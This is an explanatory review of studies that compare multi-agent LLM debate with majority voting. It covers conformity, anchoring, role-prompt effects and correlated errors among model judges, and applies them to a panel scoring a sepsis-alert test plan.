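The two proofs are compatible because they assume different things about what an agent learns from a message. In the token model, every answer adds one token, so the quotation from the footnote counts for no more than a bare "yes". In the model of Hu and colleagues, the quotation counts for more because the right interpretation explains it much better than a wrong one does. They also assume that at least one agent starts with good reasoning, which Choi and colleagues do not. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) also treats the two accounts as complementary.

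The result in the token example depends heavily on the weights. If each right answer adds two tokens, perhaps because agents with right answers argue better, an agent's expected chance of being right rises from 60% to 66%. If each wrong answer adds two tokens instead, it falls to 53%. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves a general version of the first case, in which agents give more weight to confident answers and confident answers are more likely to be right. It also finds that more varied first answers raise the starting chance of success, but that the debate itself still neither raises nor lowers that chance on average. In *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026), the improvement comes from training a model so that its private criticism of the discussion tends towards the truth.

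Whether right answers carry more weight in a debate has to be tested, and it may depend on the model. *When Debate Helps* (2026) reports that debate gained little over voting for Qwen2.5-3B, a small model whose debates were close to neutral, but that results improved over several rounds for the newer Qwen3-4B.

Choi and colleagues also measured how much debate could gain if agents never gave up a right answer. They used the answer key to freeze each agent's answer once it was right. After five rounds, average accuracy was 82.9%, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary debate and 76.9% for a vote. Nobody has the answer key in real use, so they tried two substitutes that steer agents towards the majority's answer. These reached 75.2% and 75.8%, better than ordinary debate but below a vote.

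### Seven copies, up to ten rounds

Hu and colleagues compared debate with voting on six tests, using seven copies of one model at a time. If the agents were still divided after ten rounds, a majority vote decided the answer. The table gives percentage accuracy for some of the comparisons. In LLMBar, the agents choose which of two answers better follows an instruction. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, and BIG-Bench tests reasoning.

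| Model and test | One copy | Vote of seven | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, LLMBar | 76.68 | 77.75 | 81.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, LLMBar | 65.57 | 66.22 | 69.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, TruthfulQA | 69.49 | 72.01 | 74.30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 59.84 | 62.39 | 58.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BIG-Bench | 81.74 | 81.50 | 82.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, BIG-Bench | 78.67 | 81.80 | 74.00 |

Debate did better than voting in 15 of the 22 comparisons, worse in six and the same in one. Its average advantage was only 0.3 percentage points. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest model, gained from debate on all six tests, by 2.1 points on average. The smaller models lost 0.4 points on average.

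Most of these differences are uncertain. On LLMBar, Gemini scored 77.75 ± 2.35 with voting and 81.83 ± 2.18 with debate, so the error ranges overlap slightly. The ranges overlap in every comparison except Llama's fall from 81.80 to 74.00. A question-by-question comparison could detect smaller differences.

Hu and colleagues suggest that debate adds little on easier tests, where the agents mostly agree from the start. That could explain why debate didn't help on BIG-Bench, but not why it lost nearly eight points. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must have failed there.

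The results also do not fit a martingale neatly. If debate were neutral, a panel that always became unanimous would be right about as often as a single copy. Llama's debates ended 4.7 points below a single copy on BIG-Bench, while Gemini's ended 5.2 points above one on LLMBar. The Llama agents seem to have moved towards wrong answers and the Gemini agents towards right ones, although the error ranges do not rule out chance.

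In most of Hu and colleagues' debates on JudgeBench, another test of judging answers, the agents were either all right or all wrong by the second round. Gemini's debates on this test reached the right verdict 68% of the time, so if nearly all of them ended unanimously, roughly three in ten unanimous verdicts were wrong. With a vote of four to three, the user could at least have seen that the question was difficult.

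Choi and colleagues tested five copies of Qwen 2.5 7B on seven sets of questions and found that a simple vote was right 76.9% of the time, compared with 73.8% for the best of nine debate designs. The whole gap came from arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and the debate 76%. On the other six sets, the vote averaged 73.2% and the debate 73.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the vote stayed about two points ahead of the best debate even with the arithmetic set excluded.

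A single copy was right 81% of the time, and its mistakes varied enough for a vote of five to remove almost all of them. The copies lose that benefit if they adopt one another's mistakes, so the arithmetic result doesn't necessarily mean that the average agent got worse.

### Spending the same amount on both

Hu and colleagues compared a vote of seven answers with debates that could generate ten times as many. A fairer comparison gives both methods the same number of answers. In *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine separate answers, using 23 models that anyone can download. Averaged over four tasks with checkable answers, accuracy was 80.4% for one agent, 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the vote. Debate also used 3.4 times as many tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) as the vote, because the agents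 reread the discussion.

Ferreira and colleagues found that debate was slightly less accurate than voting even in teams of different models, which might be expected to gain more from debate because their members can correct one another's blind spots. They formed 80 teams of three models and compared each team's debates with a vote on answers the same models gave separately. Debate was right 88.4% of the time and voting 89.4%, a gap of 1.04 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.52 to 1.61). The gap was about the same on a second set of questions.

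The debates corrected some errors, but the extra votes improved accuracy by at least as much. Mixed teams overturned 63.7% of their wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9% for teams of identical models. Across the study's debates, agents changed from wrong to right about twice as often as from right to wrong. Nearly all the benefit came from the first exchange of answers. A designer who already has three answers may therefore gain from one round of discussion, but would probably gain as much from collecting more answers.

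Ferreira and colleagues also found a technical fault that can make debate look worse than it is. Some transcripts grew too long for the memory allotted to the model, so the agents returned blank answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In one set of comparisons, debate trailed voting by 1.84 points, but the gap shrank to 0.06 when the researchers repeated the affected runs with more memory. Earlier studies that did not check for blank answers may have understated debate's accuracy.

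Bilgin and colleagues found similarly modest results when they compared several ways of deciding a debate. On a hard multiple-choice test, seven agents drawn from three small models scored 51.0% when the debate stopped at low entropy. The strongest of the three models scored 51.4% alone, and seven copies of it scored 53.8% when they debated under the same stopping rule. But on an easier test, five mixed agents that debated until they agreed scored 76.6%, significantly better than the strongest model alone.

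On yes-or-no questions about legal contracts, GPT-5 mini alone was right 83.4% of the time, while three debating copies reached at most 80.6% under any of the rules. The debaters could write only five sentences per turn, which may have lowered their accuracy on long contracts.

Other comparisons with equal budgets also find little difference. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate was slightly ahead on average, with many of its wins offset by losses. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) compared debate and voting at 980 combinations of settings and budget. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them, and debate was significantly ahead in 0.5%. Voting's lead was largest on small budgets and nearly disappeared on large ones, where reading the other agents' messages takes up a smaller share of the budget.

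Using a better model may help more than either debate or voting. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), debate scored 1.3 points higher than voting at equal cost, a difference within the margin of error. In the same study, every arrangement of an 8-billion-parameter model scored below a single answer from a related 70-billion-parameter model.

Voting is also unreliable when a model is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, because extra votes make that wrong answer more likely to win. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions and found that majority voting made results worse on 56.6% of them for one model and 65.7% for the other. In cases like these, correcting the majority answer requires a good argument against it.

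### Whether agents respond to reasons

An agent may change its answer in a debate simply because it gets another attempt at the question. Hao and colleagues tested this with five copies of GPT-4o on 4,900 multiple-choice questions. When the copies gave different answers, each answered again under three separate conditions.

| Procedure | Accuracy of the majority vote |
|---|---|
| First answers only | 76.22% |
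| Each agent reconsiders alone | 77.35% |
| Agents see the others' answers | 77.18% |
| Agents see the others' answers and reasoning | 77.35% |

Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the other agents' reasoning corrected the majority's answer on 107 questions and made it wrong on another 107. It also used 57% more tokens. Individual agents were more accurate on the disputed questions after reading the reasoning (45.9%) than after reconsidering alone (42.2%), but this did not improve the group's vote. *The Cost of Consensus* reports a similar result for three models on hard multiple-choice questions, where copies that corrected themselves in isolation consistently did as well as or better than copies that debated.

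To isolate the effect of reasoning, Hao and colleagues looked at agents that kept their answer when they reconsidered alone and when they saw only the others' answers, but changed it after reading the others' reasoning. In 487 cases, the agent switched to an answer that another agent had given. About 30% of these switches corrected an error, 34% replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and the rest replaced one wrong answer with another. On this evidence, right arguments were no more persuasive than wrong ones.

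Agents may also settle on an answer before they have examined an argument. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, the researchers made agents answer as soon as they had read the other agents' messages, before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the answer changes in debate were already settled at that point, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The difference was similar for one of the other two models and smaller for the third. The reasoning an agent writes afterwards may therefore have little to do with why it changed its answer, although this does not prove blind copying, since a message can contain a convincing argument.

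The prompt's instructions can add to the pressure to agree. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* used three different models and varied only the instructions on how to respond to one another's opinions. Of the questions the models initially disagreed on, they became unanimous on 33.8% when the prompt made them resistant to influence and 76.9% when it made them receptive. The share of these unanimous answers that were correct fell from 66.9% to 58.4%.

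As a result, wrong unanimous answers rose from 11.2% to 32.0% of the disputed questions, and right unanimous answers rose from about 23% to 45%. Receptiveness barely changed how often a wrong two-to-one majority turned into a right consensus, which went from 4.4% to 4.8% of such cases. The receptive agents agreed much more often but were not clearly better at recognising when the majority was wrong.

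Newer models may be less likely to change their answers during debate. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested panels that included GPT-5.6 models and found that agents kept their original option in 92% to 97% of comparisons. However, the questions were matters of opinion, so there were no errors to correct.

### When an argument can correct the answer

For debate to help, at least one agent has to notice the decisive reason. In the study by Hao and colleagues, 49% of the agents that started with a wrong answer and kept it when they reconsidered alone had no peer with the right answer. Du and colleagues found that groups could reach the right answer even when every agent started out wrong, but agents with no correct peers were only 5.6% accurate, which suggests that this is uncommon. Using different models can make it more likely that one of them notices a decisive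 detail such as a footnote, but a vote among those models can provide much of the same benefit.

The other agents also need a way to check the reason. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents debated one character at a time. They had to work out each character's role from the characters' statements, and could test any claim about a role against those statements.

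On puzzles with four characters, a vote on the first answers got every role right in 17% of cases, compared with 69% after the debate. On puzzles with eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. These gains are far larger than those on general multiple-choice questions. There was no control in which agents went through the puzzle step by step alone, so some of the improvement may come from doing that rather than from debating. A stronger model could also break ties at the end, which may have contributed. Even so, the result fits the idea that debate works best when agents can test each step of an argument.

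Finally, the agents have to recognise that the reason is sound. When the majority was wrong about a character, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4% of cases, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in as few as 3.6%. Wu and colleagues also had another model rate the arguments. Agents were right more than 90% of the time when they followed arguments it rated as sound, but most of the models were right less than 55% of the time when they didn't follow such arguments. Part of that difference is expected, since a sound argument about a logic puzzle usually leads to the right answer.

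The question about control wards meets all these conditions if the third agent quotes the footnote and the others check it in the plan. A designer could require any agent that challenges the majority to cite the exact passage, and require the others to check it before they answer again. Once they agree that the control is missing, they still have to judge whether the plan deserves a 2 or a 3 for soundness, which they can't settle by checking the text.

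## How debate shifts graded scores

Two agents may both note that a plan to test a sepsis alert has no control, yet one scores the plan's soundness 2 and the other 4. If both settle on 2 after discussion, the second agent may have corrected the weight it gave the missing control. But its score could also have moved for four other reasons that have little to do with the plan.

| Cause | What happens | How to test for it |
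|---|---|---|
| Role prompt | The prompt tells an agent to be strict, so it gives a 2 where it would otherwise give a 3 | Let the agent score alone, with and without the role |
| Anchoring | An agent sees a 2 and moves towards that number, whatever reasons come with it | Hide the scores but show the reasons |
| Conformity | An agent gives up its 4 because most of the others gave a 2 | Let the agent reconsider without seeing the others |
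| Shared bias | Every agent marks the plan down for being short | Lengthen the plan without improving it |

Comparing scores before and after a debate cannot separate these causes, because they can act together. For instance, a strict agent may write down a 2, and that number may then anchor a lenient agent. To separate the causes, experiments have to remove one element of the debate at a time.

### A strict agent and a lenient one

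Song and colleagues studied role prompts and anchoring in *Beyond Consensus*. They used 600 Korean essays and 700 summaries from SummEval. Two trained raters had scored the essays for content, organisation and expression, and three raters had scored the summaries, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The judges were GPT-4o-mini and five open models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the same model played every role.

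For the essays, the strict agent was told to assume the text was flawed and to give high scores only on clear evidence to the contrary. The lenient agent was told to recognise potential and give at least a 3 unless it saw an obvious flaw. The agents first scored separately. Then, in each of four rounds, each agent read the other's scores and reasons and could revise its own. The consensus score was the mean of their last two scores.

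The table gives averages over the six models. Error is the root-mean-square error, and rank is the Spearman correlation with the human scores.

| Procedure | Essays: mean | Error | Rank | Summaries: mean | Error | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 3.486 | | | 4.285 | | |
| Single judge | 3.345 | 0.644 | 0.504 | 3.935 | 0.682 | 0.458 |
| Strict agent alone | 2.733 | 0.973 | 0.499 | 3.672 | 0.884 | 0.447 |
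| Lenient agent alone | 3.572 | 0.582 | 0.478 | 4.228 | 0.498 | 0.417 |
| Two neutral agents debate | 3.249 | 0.733 | 0.451 | 3.964 | 0.687 | 0.447 |
| Strict and lenient agents debate | 2.900 | 0.935 | 0.424 | 3.831 | 0.813 | 0.409 |
| The same, with scores hidden | 2.767 | 1.040 | 0.399 | 3.667 | 0.994 | 0.368 |

The single judge did better than every form of debate, although its small lead over two neutral agents on the summaries may have been due to chance. When the strict and lenient agents debated, their average essay score was nearly 0.6 points below the human average.

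Song and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the strict role rather than the exchange of views. The strict agent alone gave even lower scores than the debating pair, while two neutral agents that debated for just as long gave scores fairly close to the single judge's.

This explains the level of the scores better than their order. On the essays, the strict agent alone ranked the work almost as well as the single judge (0.499 and 0.504). Two neutral agents ranked it worse after debating (0.451), which accounts for about two-thirds of the total fall from 0.504 to 0.424. Nearly all of that loss came from Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, so it may reflect those models more than debate. Still, ranking errors are harder to correct than a constant shift in scores. If a panel always scores 0.6 points too low, designers can measure the shift on some expert-scored work and add it back, but that wouldn't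 fix a panel that ranks the wrong plans highest.

### Why the strict agent prevailed

The debates ended below the midpoint of the strict and lenient agents' separate scores, at 2.90 rather than 3.15 on the essays and 3.83 rather than 3.95 on the summaries. If the agents had moved equally far towards each other, their average would have stayed at the midpoint. Their last essay scores were only 0.176 apart on average, so the lenient agent must have come down by at least 0.58 points, while the strict one rose by at most 0.26.

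Once the agents had opposing roles, discussion therefore moved the panel's average score further from the human average than it was when the agents first scored the work.

Song and colleagues report that the lenient prompt had only about a tenth of the strict prompt's effect, but they measured both effects from the human average. Compared with the single judge, the strict prompt lowered essay scores by 0.61 and the lenient prompt raised them by 0.23. On summaries, the effects were about equal, at 0.26 for the strict prompt and 0.29 for the lenient one. The summary comparison slightly understates the strict prompt's effect, because the single judge's instructions already described it as "strict and consistent". The lenient prompt clearly had an effect, and much of it disappeared in the debate.

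The wording of the instructions may be part of the reason. For essays, the strict agent could raise a score that had been too harsh, but the lenient agent had to lower any high score it had given without evidence. The instructions for summaries were more balanced, and the debated scores fell only half as far below the midpoint. The experiment did not vary this wording, and the two tasks differ in many other ways. Low scores may also be easier to argue for, since an agent can quote a flaw as evidence but has no passage to quote to show that a text has none.

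The effect also varied greatly between models, as the essay results show.

| Model | Final gap between agents | Error, single judge | Error, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.560 | 0.599 | 0.600 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.213 | 0.518 | 1.207 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.170 | 0.643 | 0.922 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.093 | 0.528 | 0.526 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.021 | 0.640 | 1.077 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.002 | 0.938 | 1.281 |

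Agreement was a poor guide to accuracy. The Qwen3.5 27B agents agreed almost perfectly and had the largest error, while the Gemma 3 4B agents stayed more than half a point apart and were about as accurate as a single judge. The Gemma 3 27B agents also converged, but on scores close to the human average.

### What hiding the scores did

Anchoring is the tendency of a number to influence a later estimate, even when the number is irrelevant. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) describes the classic demonstration, in which people watched a wheel of fortune stop and then estimated the share of African countries in the United Nations. They guessed 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65.

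Song and colleagues tested whether anchoring had made the scores worse in the debates by letting each agent read the other's reasons with every number blanked out. If anchoring were the cause, hiding the scores should have reduced the error. Instead, the error rose on both tasks, and the final gap between the agents more than doubled. The researchers conclude that visible scores mainly helped the agents to coordinate.

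With scores hidden, the lenient agent's final average on the essays was at most about 2.96, compared with 3.57 when it scored alone, so the criticisms alone were enough to lower its scores. The strict agent no longer saw the higher score that might have raised its own, which may be why the average fell further.

A score given without reasons can still affect how models grade. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, without debate. Some prompts described the text as a revision and included an attempt number and a random previous score below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with this information than without it. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Across all eight models, the average drop was 0.05 for code review and about 0.3 for the other kinds of task.

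GPT-4.1 may have reacted to being told that an earlier version had failed, rather than to the number, so this may not be anchoring in the strict sense. In one test on a piece of creative writing, it responded almost identically to previous scores between 1.0 and 3.9. In a separate test on one summary, an instruction to disregard the earlier score did not reduce the drop.

In the debates, by contrast, each score came with reasons from an agent that had just read the same essay. The two studies therefore support removing old scores from the prompt, such as the grade for a previous draft of a proposal, but give little reason to hide current scores from the agents discussing them.

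### Other models and other work

Song and colleagues also assigned the strict and lenient roles to different models, but this did not cancel the effect of the role. None of the four pairings they report was as accurate as Gemma 3 27B scoring alone, which had an error of 0.528 on the essays. The error was 0.746 when Gemma 3 27B was strict and Qwen3.5 9B was lenient. It rose to 1.143 when they swapped roles, close to the 1.077 that Qwen3.5 9B had reached when it played both.

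These are small models by current standards, but stronger ones also respond to such prompts. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, had single models grade code that 570 students wrote for a computer vision exam worth 35 points. Two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. A short preamble telling the model to grade harshly raised GPT-5.5's average error from 2.43 to 4.43 points and Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17. With the same preamble, 14 of the 17 open models had an average error of at least 8 points. Three of those effectively stopped grading, with average scores between 0 and 0.56 out of 35.

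The damage came from instructions to award the minimum defensible score and to give no partial credit for code that did not run properly. Replacing "harsh" with "fair" while keeping those instructions made little difference. In some cases, a model gave a score of zero even though its written explanation listed the partial credit the student deserved. In a debate, other agents would have received a score that contradicted its explanation.

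A detailed rubric does not necessarily protect against this. In *AI Rater Discrimination Depends on Scoring Protocol in Complex Clinical Decision-Making* (2026), the gap between lenient and strict prompts widened for all four models when they also had a rubric, in one case from 3.5 to 8.2 points. This is probably because an instruction to be strict has more effect when the model has definite criteria to apply.

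Strictness can also make scores more accurate. On a second exam, in machine learning, the harsh preamble did this for seven of the 17 open models, because they had been marking too generously. Whether a strict role introduces a bias or corrects one depends on the initial scores and on how generous the human raters are.

Song and colleagues had only two raters for each essay, and if both were generous, the panel would look harsher than it was. The lenient agent had the lowest error on both tasks but ranked the work less accurately than the single judge did, so it probably matched the raters' generosity rather than judging better. The study also tested only one pair of roles, and neither task was scientific. A research plan can have one decisive flaw that a strict agent is more likely to report, so strictness could do less harm when scoring research plans.

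### Yielding to the majority

*Beyond Consensus* cannot test conformity because its panel of two has no majority. Hao and colleagues tested it on multiple-choice questions, counting a switch as conformity only if the agent kept its original answer when it reconsidered alone. On disputed questions, about 37% of answers changed when agents reconsidered alone. Of the rest, 29% switched to another agent's answer when the agent saw the others' choices without their reasons.

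Of those 960 switches, 349 corrected an error, 295 introduced one and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another, so conformity was not always harmful. When agents score soundness, however, there is no answer key for telling good switches from bad ones.

Agreement can also depend on which agents see each other's scores. In *Local Agreement Does Not Imply Global Consensus in LLM Panels*, Hirota, Nadayanur Sathis Kanna and colleagues (2026) had 50 agents score short passages from 1 to 100, with each agent seeing only the previous scores of 14 others. Changing which 14 scores each agent saw made agreement more even across the panel, although the passages were the same and nothing indicated that the scores had become more accurate.

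Agents can also express agreement without changing their position. When Qian told agents to seek common ground on opinion questions, they strongly agreed in 71% to 96% of replies, depending on the panel, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile instructions. Yet they seldom changed their answers. In a separate probe, one model kept its choice after a challenge but often endorsed its earlier reasoning less fully. This doesn't change the answer when the options are fixed, but on a graded scale it could lower the score by a point.

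### Position, length and reported majorities

A shared bias is harder to see in a debate because every agent may find the same bad reason persuasive. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested for such biases by making changes that should not affect the verdict. They swapped the order of two answers, lengthened one without improving it, or added a statement that most people preferred one. They then measured the consistency rate, the share of verdicts that stayed the same.

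In each debate, a judge scored both answers, a critic challenged its verdict, and the judge could revise its scores over three rounds. In a separate design, a final judge read several models' independent judgements without taking part in a discussion. The table gives consistency rates for DeepSeek-V3 on 480 pairs of answers. DeepSeek-V3 played both judge and critic in the debate. The last column gives its results as the final judge, when it read four models' verdicts, including its own.

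| Change | Single judge | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Final judge outside the debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in the other order | 82.1% | 71.5% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 82.5% |
| One answer longer | 74.6% | 68.7% | 69.6% | 70.4% | 76.5% |
| "Most people prefer this one" | 74.8% | 72.1% | 73.3% | 71.9% | 73.3% |

Across all the models and both sets of answers, the first round of debate reduced consistency by an average of 9.4 percentage points in the test for position, 8.4 in the test for length and 4.4 in the test for the reported majority. Consistency fell by 11.1 points in a fourth test, where the models had to work through the question themselves before judging the answers. It recovered little or not at all in later rounds.

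Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. The consistency rate cannot fully establish this, because it counts every changed verdict, including changes away from the longer or more popular answer. The comparison also doesn't control for the fact that two debates about identical answers can end differently. The prompts encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which probably made the verdicts less stable. Some of the fall in consistency may therefore be due to instability rather than stronger bias.

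The final judge avoided most of the problem. On average, it was 1.4 points less consistent than a single judge, with no significant difference for position. Letting it choose the best existing judgement worked about as well as letting it write its own. Pools of three or four judgements did better than pools of two, but there was no clear overall advantage over a single judge.

A critic without position bias also helped. When GPT-4o-mini debated a copy of itself on the 480 pairs, its position consistency was 64.8% after three rounds. Consistency was 83.1% with a critic altered to be unaffected by answer order, and 79.3% for GPT-4o-mini alone. This remedy addresses only position bias, and there is no comparable way to stop length or style from affecting a model's judgement.

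### Three models on Persian literary texts

Debate looks less harmful when the agents have no opposing roles. Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score 200 short Persian literary texts from 1 to 3. The models first scored separately, then read one another's assessments and could revise their own. Five graduate students provided the human scores. The table shows how closely the debate scores and a majority vote of the same three models each matched the students' average, measured by Spearman correlation.

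| Quality | Vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Fluency of ideas | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Elaboration | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Emotion | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Creativity | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Attractiveness | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Debate had higher correlations on five of the six qualities, but never by more than 0.06. With 200 texts, each correlation is uncertain by about that much, so Modarres and colleagues reasonably treat the two methods as equivalent. Having the models explain their scores to one another did not help either.

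The students' averages were not very reliable, which limits how closely any method could match them. For attractiveness, their reliability was 0.40, so even a perfect scorer would reach a correlation of only about 0.63 (the square root of 0.40). The panel's correlation was 0.12, far below that limit, so even with discussion the models were poor at predicting what these readers found attractive.

The study measured only rank, so it would not have detected a shift in level like the one in the Korean essays.

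### Roles for arguing, not for scoring

Opposing roles may still be useful if the agents that hold them do not give scores. In *MADRAG* (Keramati, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), one agent described only an essay's strengths and another only its weaknesses. A final judge then read the essay, the rubric, both arguments and example essays that people had already scored, with one example for every level of the scale where possible. These examples are also anchors, but they give the judge real information and do not all push its score in the same direction.

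With GPT-5, weighted kappa with the human scores for ideas was 0.75 on one set of school essays and 0.67 on another, compared with 0.69 and 0.53 between the human raters. For conventions such as spelling and grammar, the model reached only 0.19 on the first set, compared with 0.57 for the humans. Keramati and colleagues attribute the better calibration mainly to the scored examples and credit the debate with improvements on higher-level qualities such as ideas. The examples may therefore help more than the debate. Hu and colleagues also found that a debate between two opposing sides before a judge usually did worse than a single model on questions with right answers.

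For the sepsis plan, these results favour neutral prompts for every agent that scores. The panel should keep the agents' first scores so that the hospital can test whether discussion improves on a plain average of those scores, using plans its clinicians have already graded. If the hospital uses discussion, one round is a sensible limit, since later rounds rarely repaired the damage in either *Judging with Many Minds* or *Beyond Consensus*. A separate agent can search for flaws without giving a score. A final judge then needs the plan itself and examples that clinicians have scored, because an agent whose task is to find flaws will report some in almost any plan.

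## How many independent opinions a panel holds

The value of a panel depends on how often its members make the same mistakes, which researchers can measure on work with known scores. If nine scoring agents approve a plan to test a sepsis alert, and all overlook the missing control wards for the same reason, their approval may give the hospital little more information than one agent's would.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

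The usual argument for panels goes back to a theorem published in 1785 by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet. The theorem assumes that voters choose between two options, one of which is correct, that each voter has the same chance, above one half, of choosing correctly, and that their errors are independent. Under these conditions, adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes the majority more likely to be right, and that likelihood approaches certainty as the group grows.

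Suppose nine agents independently decide whether the plan has a valid control, and each is right 70% of the time. The chance that exactly five are right is 126 × 0.7⁵ × 0.3⁴, or 17.2%, where 126 is the number of ways to choose five agents from nine. Adding the chances that six, seven, eight or nine are right gives a 90.1% chance that the majority is right. Unanimous verdicts would be more reliable, with about one wrong for every 2,000 right. But if each agent were right only 40% of the time, the majority would be right 27% of the time.

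Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that voters who never communicate can still make the same errors, because they saw the same evidence or learned to think the same way. Scoring agents that work separately still read the same plan, and they have probably learned from much of the same text.

### The effective number of votes

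Suppose each of k agents makes errors with a variance of σ², and the errors of any two agents have a correlation of r. The sum of their errors then contains k variances of σ² and k(k − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average error:

σ²[1 + (k − 1)r] / k.

The average of n independent errors has a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

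n = k / [1 + (k − 1)r].

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured an average error correlation of 0.391 among nine models. The nine models are therefore equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or 2.56.

| Models on the panel | Effective votes at r = 0.391 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
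| 3 | 1.68 |
| 5 | 1.95 |
| 9 | 2.18 |
| Unlimited | 2.56 |

This number describes how much an average varies, so it does not directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) offers a way to estimate that accuracy, using a model in which each question's difficulty sets the chance that any one LLM answers it correctly. Given that difficulty, the LLMs answer independently. The difficulties follow a beta distribution, which spreads out as r increases.

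If voters average 70% accuracy on yes-or-no questions and r is 0.391, a majority vote of nine would be right about 74% of the time under this model, compared with 90% if the voters were independent. An unlimited number of voters would reach only 75%, because each voter is more likely to be wrong than right on the remaining quarter of the questions. About 11% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong.

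Liu tested the approach on seven sets of problems that models solved separately. The approach predicted the panel's accuracy to within three percentage points on average. Shared errors were much more common when there were fewer possible answers. All the models gave the same wrong answer to 14.3% of questions on a ten-option test, but to none of 60 competition mathematics problems, which have many more possible wrong answers. A five-point scale also has few possible scores, so models are likely to agree on wrong scores often.

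### A bias that averaging does not remove

Error correlation shows whether agents' errors rise and fall together from one plan to the next. It does not register an error that is the same on every plan. Suppose each agent's score is the plan's true quality, plus a bias b that all the agents share, plus an independent error with variance σ². The mean squared error of the average of k scores is

b² + σ²/k.

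If b is half a point and σ is one point, the root-mean-square error is 1.12 points for one agent, 0.76 for three and 0.60 for nine. Adding more agents can never bring it below 0.5. The agents' errors are uncorrelated, so nine agents count as nine effective votes, even though all nine score half a point too high on average.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found what looks like a shared bias in graded scores. They compared human scores with those of four models: three small current ones from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and Jev, which returns a probability for each permitted score and writes no text. The models did not debate. On six of seven sets of graded work, all four gave lower average scores than people did.

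The gap was largest on essays by English learners. People put 36.3% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of the four models put more than 4.2% there. Weighted kappa averaged 0.38 between the models but 0.18 between the models and people. Some of the gap arises because the researchers rounded average human scores up when they fell halfway between two levels, as nearly half of the essay scores did.

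The median of the models' scores was never significantly more accurate than the scores of the most accurate single model. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the human raters may have followed conventions that were missing from the models' rubric. If so, a better rubric could improve accuracy even though a larger panel would not. The bias also doesn't affect every model. Perplexity's Decider, a second model of Jev's type, gave exactly the human score on 51.0% of the essay ratings, about as often as individual raters matched their colleagues' average (51.4%).

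### Nine models on three inference tests

Kohli used nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In two of the three main datasets, MNLI and SNLI, the models read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. In the third, AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two hypotheses. For each item, 100 people gave labels, and the most common label was treated as the right answer. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset, with equal shares of low, medium and high disagreement among the annotators.

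The models answered separately, and the majority answer became the panel's answer. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models picked the better of two chatbot answers and were scored against a fixed answer key. Kohli predicted how independent voters would do by simulating votes that kept each model's usual pattern of errors but removed the models' tendency to err on the same items.

| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
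|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective votes | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority of nine | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Best single model | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
| Simulated independent voters | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

All nine models were wrong on 51 MNLI items, whereas independent voters would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. The models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of those (9.1%). Independent voters would be wrong on about 0.02% of the items on which they were unanimous.

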